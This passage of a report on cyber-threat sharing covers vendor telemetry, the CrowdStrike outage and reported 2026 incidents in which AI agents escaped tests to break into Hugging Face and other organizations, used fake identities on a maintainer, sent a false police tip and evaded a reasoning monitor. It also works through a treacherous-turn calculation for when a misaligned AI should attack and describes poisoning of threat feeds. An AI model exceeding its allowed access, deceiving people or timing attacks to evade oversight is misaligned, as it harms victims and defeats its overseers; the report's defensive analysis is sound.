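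Microsoft chose which outbreaks to write about, and its posts on all three are old and invite readers to try a product. Vendors' newer figures are often totals, which don't show how quickly customers were protected. For example, Chrome stopped more than seven billion malicious notifications a day on Android devices in early 2026, according to PrimeTel's *Google Chrome shields Android users from seven billion malicious notifications*. Protection is sometimes slow, as with the malicious files in the VirusTotal study that most engines missed for more than a week.

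### When every file is new

The Bad Rabbit verdict could spread by hash because the tenth customer downloaded the same file as the first. But in the Microsoft data that Stewart (2017) presented in *Stuck Between a ROC and a Hard Place*, 96% of malware appeared only once. These one-off threats made up 55% of all encounters, so a verdict on an earlier copy could have helped with at most 45%.

A vendor has to recognize a new program from its resemblance to old ones or from what it does. Microsoft had some success with this against Dexphot, malware that kept changing its form and ran partly without ordinary files. Defender stopped most of it before it ran, and Microsoft credits models of the malware's behavior with catching cases that slipped through. Microsoft also uses models that count only suspicious features, so an attacker can't evade them by padding malware with innocent-looking code.

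An AI that wrote a new program for every victim would still have to get past the detection models, and it could test its programs privately only against the part of the product that runs on a PC. Microsoft points out that an attacker has to contact the cloud service to test a program against the cloud models, which gives the company a chance to react. A careless AI might therefore alert Microsoft before it had attacked anyone.

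### Blocking for a whole population

Some services protect people who have never bought a security product. Google Safe Browsing warns about dangerous websites and downloads in Chrome and several other browsers. Ackerman and Li (2025) report in *Defending 1 billion Chrome users with Enhanced Protection* that it reaches 5 billion devices. More than a billion users had the optional Enhanced Protection mode, which adds AI models to detect signs of phishing and scams. 9to5Google (2025) reports that this mode also runs over 300,000 deep scans of suspicious files a month, partly to find previously unseen malware.

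Google used to update its list of harmful sites every 30 to 60 minutes, although many of those sites are online for less than 10 minutes, according to TechRound's *Google Enhances Chrome's Safe Browsing With Real-Time Updates*. Even if Google had identified a 10-minute site the moment it went up, only a sixth to a third of browsers would have received the new list before it went offline. Google now updates the list constantly and uses privacy techniques intended to keep it from learning which sites people visit.

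The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) introduced its Share and Defend service in May 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's Cyber Service for Telcos Blocks One Billion Malicious Site Attempts*. The NCSC sends internet providers lists of malicious sites, and the providers stop their customers from reaching those sites. BT (2025), the first large partner, describes the sharing as near real time. Some entries come from businesses, banks and members of the public who report phishing. Others come from the NCSC's filter for public bodies, so evidence from a local council's network can help protect a household.

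By April 2026 the service covered 46 million mobile users and 12 million fixed-line subscribers, according to Computer Weekly's *BT has now blocked over a billion clicks to malicious websites*. BT and its mobile brand EE had blocked more than a billion clicks. That total includes visits to scam sites, so it is a poor measure of how many break-ins the service prevented. Each provider decides for itself which sites to block.

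Safe Browsing and Share and Defend would do little against an AI that broke into a company's server through a software flaw, because no employee would have to click on anything. Share and Defend might still help if the AI's malware looked up a listed domain. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a broader UK plan for a national program to build agentic detection, analysis and response.

### Whom and what these networks miss

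A company that uses another vendor's product gets none of this protection directly. A vendor's market share therefore determines both how many attacks the vendor can observe and how many targets it can protect.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a product runs on 20% of 100,000 targets and recognizes one in ten attempts on its customers' machines. On average, the vendor first recognizes the attack after 50 attempts. If attempts double every 10 minutes and the vendor protects its other customers within a minute, only about 54 attempts have been made by then. With a transfer of 0.4, the vendor then stops about 8,000 of the later attempts, but nearly 80,000 of the remaining targets run other products.

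Vendors compete on what they can detect, and in the planted-file experiment only five shared what they had extracted. The harm from not sharing depends on how many vendors recognize an attack on their own. If five vendors each protect a fifth of the targets and all recognize the attack, together they stop about 40,000 attempts, and sharing would save only a few early victims. If only one recognizes it, sharing could raise the number stopped from 8,000 to 40,000, and this case seems more likely with a new kind of attacker.

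Fast distribution doesn't help with an attack that no product recognizes. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses the company's own remote-management software may bring no unfamiliar file to analyze. The vendor still receives telemetry, but it looks like ordinary administration. Microsoft notes that many attack techniques also occur in legitimate software. For example, malware and legitimate programs may both install a service to keep themselves running. Defender therefore sends the cloud a record of which program started which, because a sequence can be suspicious even when no single step is.

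Blocking automatically on such evidence would sometimes lock out a real administrator, so a cautious vendor would send an alert and let the customer decide, which brings back the human delay. Even a correct verdict may give the vendor little information that helps its other customers, because a password stolen from one company usually doesn't work at another.

### The update that crashed 8.5 million machines

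A vendor that can protect all its customers within minutes can also crash their computers just as quickly. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its Windows customers a small file of patterns to match against activity on their machines, and computers that received it began to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

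The failure shut down 8.5 million devices and caused $5.4 billion in losses, according to figures the chairman of the House homeland security committee cited in Healthcare IT News' *CrowdStrike all but assures Capitol Hill*. Airlines canceled 3,000 flights, hospitals canceled surgeries, and the failure disrupted emergency call centers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*.

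CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting error. The definition for this type of pattern listed 21 pieces of information about an event, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier patterns accepted anything in the 21st place, so the software had never needed to read it. One of the new patterns required a particular value there, which made the software read past the end of its data. Because the software ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the file because it also assumed that the software would supply all 21.

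Withdrawing the file didn't rescue machines that kept crashing before they could download the correction. People had to repair many of them by hand, and it took until July 29 for about 99% of the usual number to be back online. A block like the one for Bad Rabbit is easier to undo, because it comes from the vendor's server, where the vendor can change it. It could still do serious damage if it hit an essential Windows file.

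CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone. It skipped these stages for pattern files, which it used to respond quickly to new threats. But the faulty file was meant to gather telemetry on possible new techniques, not to stop an outbreak, so a slower release would probably have done customers very little harm.

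CrowdStrike now releases pattern files to a small group first and widens the release in steps, checking telemetry at each one. Customers can also choose to wait, but CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers warned Congress that those who do may lack the latest threat intelligence, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates*.

If CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file to 1% of those machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The table estimates the harm from pausing at that point when the update is a real warning. It uses the invented example from the section on models, with a time to protection of 10 minutes when there is no pause, and ignores the small group that gets the update first.

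| Pause before full release | Attempts stopped if attacks double every 10 minutes | Attempts stopped at a steady 1,000 attacks an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19,600 | about 19,800 |
| 20 minutes | 18,400 | 19,700 |
| 1 hour | 0 | about 19,600 |
| 1 day | 0 | about 15,000 |

A 20-minute pause barely reduces the update's value against either attacker, while an hour makes it useless against the faster one. Twenty minutes would probably have been enough to catch the CrowdStrike fault if software had been monitoring the test group, because machines crashed the next time Windows reported an event of the relevant kind, and it is easy to notice when a whole group stops responding. Other faults take longer to appear, such as a block on a program that accountants open once a month.

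During an outbreak, a vendor could send reversible blocks immediately and roll out everything else in stages. It would then need a rule for deciding what counts as an outbreak, and an attacker who could plant a convincing false warning would try to trigger that rule.

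## Attacks by AI systems and how news of them spread

Sharing centers, patches and security vendors all rely on information from an early attack. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a capable misaligned AI might cooperate while it was weak and attack only when nobody could stop it, because it would understand that people could retrain it or shut it down if it attacked too soon and failed. He called this the treacherous turn. Defenders would then have as little time to warn one another as in the simultaneous attack described in the section on models.

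### Would there be any first strikes?

A common reply is that a patient AI probably won't be the first misaligned AI. Developers build many systems, and weaker or less careful ones may attack too early and get caught. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that people may get only one chance with an AI that could overpower them, but they can still learn from earlier experiments and failures.

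Waiting also carries risks for the AI, because its developer may replace it with a newer model or discover its goals. Suppose an attack today would succeed with probability s and an attack next year with probability w, and let r be the chance that the developer removes the AI before then. Waiting gives the AI a better chance if

(1 − r) × w > s

With invented values of 5% for s, 50% for w and 20% for r, waiting gives a 40% chance of success, so the AI waits. If w is only 6%, waiting gives 4.8%, so the AI does slightly better by attacking now. It might also never attack if it could get enough of what it wanted by cooperating.

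*My response to AI 2027* (2025), by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives a reason to think w could stay low. It responds to a scenario in which a misaligned AI hides its aims for years and then kills nearly everyone. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the attacker vast new abilities but leaves everyone else's defenses close to today's. He expects defenders to have advanced AI too, which could help them find and remove flaws in their own software. This works only if the defenders' AI is on their side. If most security products ran on copies of the misaligned model, better AI could make their customers less safe.

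In 2026 several AI models attacked real organizations without anyone intending it, and they left plenty of evidence. These attacks support the reply to Bostrom but can't refute him, because an AI that was hiding successfully would cause no incidents. Bostrom also expected early accidents, and he worried that people would see them become rarer as systems improved and conclude that smarter systems are safer.

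When Anthropic recreated one of the 2026 incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic found some evidence that better training explains the improvement. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how they would treat real targets.

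### People misusing a model

The best-known AI-run attack before 2026 was a case of misuse by people. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. The company concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the agent to spy on about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. People chose the targets and made a handful of important decisions, but Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

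Over the next ten days Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Other defenders had to wait for its public report of November 13, about two months after detection. The report described the stages of the campaign but gave few indicators, and security researchers complained that they could not search their own networks for the attackers or check Anthropic's claims.

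The missing indicators might not have helped much by then, because the attackers had had two months to change their addresses and, according to Anthropic, relied mostly on widely available tools. The indicators would have been more useful in September. The bans worked faster than any published list could, because each one ended an account's use of Claude against all targets at once, but they couldn't stop the group from opening new accounts or switching to another company's model.

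### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own monitoring detected the break-in from a combination of security alerts, which a language model had sorted. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published its account on July 16, the same week it detected the attack. When it published, it still didn't know which model was responsible.

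OpenAI said on July 21 that its own models had escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers, according to Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

Earlier signs had appeared inside OpenAI. According to its technical report, they began in May, when agents in its test systems started communicating with one another in unexpected ways. OpenAI says that in early July, agents compromised an internal system and caused an outage. Only OpenAI could have warned anyone at that stage, because there was no outside victim yet. A report of agents exchanging messages would have given other developers about two months to check their own tests, though they might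 have dismissed it.

Hugging Face's first post advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. It listed no indicators of compromise, although the company had extracted some. Network addresses would probably have been little help to other organizations anyway, because the agent worked from many short-lived machines and through public services that are hard to block.

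A more detailed technical timeline followed on July 27. The security company Elastic then matched the stages of the attack to detection rules that its customers could already use. If the match is right, the AI attacker behaved enough like human intruders that existing descriptions of their techniques also applied to it. However, Elastic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and matching rules to a published timeline is easier than catching an attack in progress. On the same day, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs had reviewed.

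The case partly supports Buterin's argument. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and did in hours what would usually take days. But it first tried commercial models, which blocked the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM 5.2, one of the models that Vasan and colleagues tested, and ran it on its own computers. An organization without such a model ready would have lost time.

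### Break-ins that the victims missed

OpenAI's statement led Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day Anthropic had found three cases of Claude models breaking into real organizations, the earliest in April. The models had been looking for a hidden piece of data in a fictional network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left them connected.

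Anthropic notified the three organizations on July 27. The two it reached had not noticed anything. In August it found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

These cases provide rare direct evidence about p, the chance that a defender recognizes and reports an attack. Neither of the two organizations could have warned anyone, however good the sharing channel. But two victims are too few to estimate p, and the sample is biased because a search of the attacker's records will find attacks that victims missed. Hugging Face's own detection is evidence for a higher p.

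Automatic protection worked better in one of the three cases. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that scans such packages, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic later gave PyPI the relevant indicators.

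Anthropic at first blamed the break-ins mainly on the faulty test setup, because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. After further study, it concluded in September that the models were also misaligned, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to cause harm to complete a task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to conceal evidence. The models therefore resemble the careless systems in the reply to Bostrom more than the patient AI in his argument.

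### The UK test

On July 25, two days after Anthropic stopped its own cybersecurity tests, AI agents began acting outside the limits of a test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with several models. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations.

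Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 in which AISI tested Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth involved an OpenAI model. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code for a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff found the malicious code and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI briefed the authorities that day, including the National Cyber Security Centre. Before publishing its report on August 4, AISI also told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with GitHub to notify users and remove what the agent had left behind. AISI found no resulting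 real-world harm.

OpenAI's public warning had appeared four days before the first of these actions. Anthropic acted on it within two days, but AISI continued to allow open internet access in its cyber tests. AISI later wrote that it had not revisited its judgment about internet access quickly enough as models improved. It may not have seen OpenAI's case as relevant, since OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed test and AISI's had permission to go online. A recipient has to recognize that a warning applies to it, which is harder when the warning is a general lesson than when it is an address to block.

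The agents also learned from one another. One left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Attackers can pool what they learn on the same public platforms that defenders use.

### A false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers less serious behavior. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around data access restrictions. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House.

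Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case in more detail. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it.

The police learned of the false tip from Anthropic on October 7, 81 days after it was sent (CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026)). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticized Anthropic for the delay. The spam filter had prevented any harm to an investigation, but it had also kept the police from noticing that an AI was filling in their forms.

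Anthropic did not name the organizations in its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It limited the details for the same reason. Other website owners therefore learned what kinds of behavior to expect but got little they could search for in their own logs.

### What a developer can see

The table compares how these incidents came to light. All but the first were unintended.

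| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | September 2025 | Anthropic, in mid-September | November 13, 2025 |
| Hugging Face intrusion | July 2026 | Hugging Face, within days; OpenAI also detected its models' behavior | July 16, 2026 |
| First three Claude break-ins | April to July 2026 | Anthropic, on July 24 | July 30, 2026 |
| Fourth Claude break-in | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | September 2026 |
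| UK test | July 25 to 28, 2026 | A maintainer, who refused the code; AISI, on July 28 | August 4, 2026 |
| False police tip | July 18, 2026 | Anthropic, on a date it has not made public | October 9, 2026 |

Developers noticed so many of these attacks because they can see far more than a victim can. A victim may find a few strange logins in its logs, while the developer's transcript can contain the model's instructions, its written reasoning, every command it issued and every organization it attacked. In the espionage campaign, Anthropic could connect attacks on about 30 targets that mostly could not see one another's networks. OpenAI identified further organizations whose exposed credentials its agents had used in the attack on Hugging Face.

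A developer can also search its records long after an attack. For its September report, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic found no other cases as severe as the four it already knew about.

The view helps other defenders only if the developer looks in time. The fourth break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic has since added more thorough monitoring, which it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In tests on the known incidents, its new monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, missed the PyPI case because Claude wrote that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this too. A monitor that relies on a model's own account of its actions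 may fail against an AI that misleads itself or others.

The developer also has to be willing to tell others, and a company may hesitate to admit that its own product was attacking other organizations (see the section on economic models). Developers' record so far is mixed. Anthropic disclosed break-ins that at least two of the victims had missed, and OpenAI identified its models as the attacker five days after Hugging Face's post. In August, OpenAI also published an account of further incidents that two outside testers had found.

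But outsiders disclosed another case before OpenAI did. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

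This visibility depends on the model running on computers that the developer, or a company working with it, can monitor. Hugging Face valued keeping its data on its own systems when it ran the open-weight GLM 5.2, but the same privacy would hide an attacker. A closed model could also run where its developer can't monitor it if a thief copied its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or if the model was misaligned and copied its own weights to other computers.

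In those cases the developer would have no transcript to search and no account to ban. The company renting out the computers might notice unusual traffic or payments, but it would not normally see the model's reasoning. Defenders would again have to rely on victims' logs and security vendors' telemetry. The incidents of 2026 may therefore be too hopeful a guide to how well developers could trace a misaligned AI that had escaped their control.

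### Sharing among developers and with government

AI developers have had their own formal channel for sharing information since March 2025, when the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers flaws in AI models, threats involving them and dangerous new capabilities. It sets no public deadline for a warning.

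There is little public evidence of how the agreement works in an emergency. According to its July report, Anthropic decided to search its records because of OpenAI's public disclosure of July 21. Members of the forum may also have exchanged private warnings without mentioning them publicly. Even a fast exchange among its members would leave out Hugging Face, AISI, many developers of open-weight models and nearly all potential victims.

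The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a broader channel, an AI-ISAC led by the Department of Homeland Security, which would share information about AI-related security threats with critical infrastructure sectors. It could pass a developer's evidence to hospitals and power companies, which the Frontier Model Forum is not set up to do. But like other ISACs, it would have to deal with free riding and with members that can't act on a warning automatically.

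In July 2026, the White House set up a coordination group of AI developers and providers of essential services. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), it includes makers of open-source models, but the White House cyber director didn't say which developers had joined. The group shares software vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems discover, so that its members don't duplicate work. This could help them handle the many vulnerabilities found by programs like Project Glasswing. However, these are not reports of attacks, and the group's announced purpose doesn't include warnings about a model's own misconduct.

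On October 4, President Trump announced another task force, the Super Intelligence Force, meant to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure and civil society groups. Geller (2026) points out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA is absent from the project. That could slow the spread of warnings, because the task force would need another way to reach the defenders who use AIS and the KEV catalog.

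On November 12, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. It also discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). One of the task force's three subcommittees handles incident reporting and response. The meeting produced no rule or new legal protection.

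A duty or incentive to report "AI-powered attacks" would depend on victims knowing that an AI was involved. Hugging Face worked out that one was, but the two organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed an attack. Other victims could mistake an AI for a human criminal. A rule based on what the attacker did would capture more first strikes. Developers could compare those reports with their transcripts to find out whether one of their models was responsible.

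### Legal duties on AI developers

California was the first US state to require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

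The definition covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A thief could copy a model without triggering the duty until somebody was hurt, even though the developer could no longer see what the copy was doing. Most of the incidents of 2026 seem to fall outside the definition because they injured nobody. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose incidents like the one on the German wiki.

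Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act sets a broader duty, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for the first report. A developer has two days if its model may have contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. It has 10 days for a death and 15 for other serious harm, such as harm to health.

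In September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki episode to it but would not say when, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported it before or after the researchers published. Neither the Commission's confirmation nor OpenAI's public statement indicates that anyone else was warned as a result.

These deadlines could still matter against a slow attacker. The section on models describes a quiet attacker whose attempts double every week and go unnoticed until there have been 20,000. With the other invented values unchanged, a warning after five days would stop about 13,400 later attempts, and one after 15 days would stop about 2,300. But both laws set deadlines only for reporting to an authority, not for warning potential victims. California's office is due to publish only anonymized annual summaries, beginning in 2027, which may help lawmakers but will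 arrive too late to stop an attack.

### A proposed fusion center

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Rebecca Hersman (2026), a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argues for a permanent center where government and AI companies combine what they know about threats. Her example is the government's decision on June 12, 2026, to force Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision and restored access on June 30. According to Hersman, the two sides lacked a shared factual basis and had to invent rules during the dispute.

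Several research groups have proposed something similar. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants a "federal fusion point for AI risk information", and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants the government to share intelligence with leading developers. The government and developers each have evidence the other lacks, so by sharing it they might recognize an attack that neither would notice alone. For example, an intelligence agency might know that a foreign group is trying to steal a model's weights, while only the developer can see that an unusual account is copying files.

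Hersman's main concern is misuse by people, especially states. She expects biological threats to come next and thinks channels for sharing information about cyber threats are already better developed. A center designed to deal with misuse by people would need a wider mandate to handle a model that attacked without anyone's instruction. It would also have to get its warnings to organizations whose staff lack security clearances.

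## Poisoned, leaked and compromised warnings

An attacker would have good reason to target the fusion center that Hersman proposes, or any other channel that many defenders rely on. A misaligned AI could send false warnings through it, read the true ones, or take over one of its members. Governments may also split the pool because they fear foreign members will do these things.

### False warnings

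Experts are bad at recognizing a false warning just by reading it. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2, an early language model, on security news and reports, then had it continue the opening sentences of real texts. Ten security professionals, shown a mixture of real and fake texts, accepted 79% of the fakes as true and 74% of the real ones. By these counts they were right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, though the paper also gives a figure of 36.8%. Unlike analysts at work, the professionals could not look anything up.

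Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025) got a similar result in *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?* with a model small enough to run on a home computer. Professionals correctly distinguished its reports from authentic ones about 50% of the time. A purpose-built detector scored 98.5% on test data and 88.5% on unfamiliar data. But the detector flags machine-written text, so it might also reject honest warnings that an analyst drafted with a language model.

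The automatic filters that many organizations use to pick out security news from social media and blogs can also fail. Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025), in *False Alarms, Real Damage*, wrote irrelevant texts that imitated the style of vulnerability notices and included invented CVE numbers. A specialized filter let 97% of them through, and ChatGPT-4o let 75% through when used as a filter. An attacker could use such texts to keep analysts busy during a real attack.

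These tests used models that are now old. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested newer models as agents that look up write-ups of software flaws and use them to plan an attack. The researchers planted write-ups that each contained a false technical claim and took 30 to 60 minutes to produce. When no other document contradicted the claim, Claude accepted it in all five hacking exercises tested, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro accepted it in all nine of theirs.

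Park and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 with false claims about real vulnerabilities. The model rejected all three claims about well-documented flaws such as Log4Shell, but it accepted seven of the eight about flaws published after its training data ended. It rejected the eighth, about the database program Redis, because it had learned enough about how Redis works. An earlier Claude model had accepted that claim. Better models may therefore resist more false claims, but they still need evidence to check a claim against.

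That makes the first days of an AI's campaign the best time to plant false information, because few true reports exist yet. The agents in this experiment were planning attacks, not maintaining blocklists, so applying the result to defenders is an inference. But several of the false claims made agents dismiss a real flaw as unusable, and a defender who believed such a claim might delay patching.

An attacker can also vouch for its own infrastructure in advance. In *AuthRank*, Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) invented a blog post that described a suspicious domain as a harmless update service and recommended suppressing alerts about it. A language model with access to the post answered that the domain was benign. One planted document was enough because nobody else had written about the domain.

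Some errors occur without an attacker. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral on 350 real threat reports and found that their answers were inconsistent and their confidence estimates were poor.

### How much poison a feed can tolerate

A few false entries could persuade recipients to stop blocking automatically. Let f be the share of false indicators in a feed, B the benefit of blocking a real threat, and C the cost of blocking a legitimate service. Automatic blocking is worthwhile only if

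f < B / (B + C)

If a wrong block does 20 times as much harm as a correct one prevents, the limit is 4.8%, so a feed with five false entries in every 100 does more harm than good. Suppose recipients then turn off automatic blocking and a, the share of remaining targets that apply a warning, falls from 0.5 to 0.1. In the earlier example with 75,000 remaining targets, sharing would stop 3,000 attempts instead of 15,000.

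Low-regret blocking raises the limit because it keeps C small. If a wrong block does no more harm than a correct one prevents, the feed remains useful until half its entries are false. Lists of known safe items help in the same way. Microsoft, for example, gives incident responders the hashes of its own programs so that they don't mistake those programs for malware.

But an attacker who knows the rules can choose a target that they allow to be blocked. For example, APL's workflow approved newly registered domains for blocking. If a hospital group set up a new website for emergency messages during an attack, a false report could cut people off from it.

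### Warnings that the attacker can read

Microsoft's Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security vendors details of flaws in Microsoft software before the patches come out, so they can prepare protection for their customers. For example, on July 14, 2026, the day Microsoft released that month's patches, Zscaler (2026) announced that it already had protection in place for 26 of the flaws. But a member that leaks the details gives attackers the same head start.

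One leak is established. According to Microsoft's *MAPP Update*, Microsoft removed a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, from the program in 2012 after finding that it had broken its confidentiality agreement.

The leak in the better-known case, from 2025, is still only suspected. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws* reports that a researcher demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest in May. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro says that MAPP members received notices on June 24, July 3 and July 7. According to ProPublica, Microsoft dates the first attacks by Chinese hackers to July 7, a day before it released a patch.

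Childs called a leak from a member "the likeliest scenario" in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. The timing fits, because the July 7 attackers can't have learned about the flaw from a patch released the next day. They could still have found it independently or heard about it from someone outside the program. Later attackers didn't need a leak. The July 8 patch only partly fixed the flaws, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025), so they could have studied it to find what it had missed.

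Microsoft investigated and declined to name any member. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* (2025) says Microsoft "evidently" found leaks, but the spokesperson it quotes said only that the company reviews members and removes those that break their contracts.

Microsoft changed the rules that July. Members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China, no longer receive code that demonstrates an attack, only a general written description when the patch comes out. The restriction reduces the damage a leak could do, but companies that may have done nothing wrong lose their head start, and their customers are exposed for longer. About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the program. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) reports that some of them were long-established vendors with large international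 businesses, and that one researcher thought it reasonable for Microsoft to include them. It also reports that some Chinese security companies take part in offensive hacking.

The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of members. If each of n members independently has a 1% chance of leaking a given warning, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99^n

That is 6% for six members and 63% for 100. Small groups may not lose much coverage, since Katti and colleagues found that a few well-chosen partners were nearly as useful as the whole network. But a group has to know which few organizations will face the same attacker.

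A misaligned AI could use a leaked warning to find an unpatched flaw or to learn which of its own addresses to abandon. A security product that blocks an attempt without explanation reveals less, because the attacker learns that the attempt failed but not how the product detected it.

### Members and models that the attacker controls

A misaligned AI inside a member organization could read the warnings the member receives, delete alerts about its own activity, and send false warnings with a valid signature. In the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 got into a security company's systems, but nobody has reported that it touched the company's warnings, so what an AI could do with them after getting in is an inference.

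How much harm the AI could do depends on which member it controlled. With a small hospital under its control, the pool would lose little more than that hospital's reports. But if it controlled the company that supplied most of the indicators in AIS in 2024, or one of the "nexus" vendors from the planted-file experiment, it could suppress or falsify warnings from thousands of organizations. Fear of such a compromise can also make members leave, and AIS has already lost its largest federal contributor over security concerns.

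The AI might not need to break in if defenders used the same model, or one with the same weaknesses, to analyze their alerts. Park and colleagues demonstrated part of this problem when the same false write-ups misled models from three developers. One deceptive document could therefore mislead even defenders who had deliberately chosen different suppliers. The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* found no paper testing whether models specialized in threat intelligence resist fake reports any better.

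Those models' mistakes were unintentional. A defender's model might deliberately ignore an attack by a copy of itself, but that is a further inference. The model would have to share the attacker's goals and recognize the attacker's work from the logs, and the experiments above test neither condition.

### A pool divided by politics

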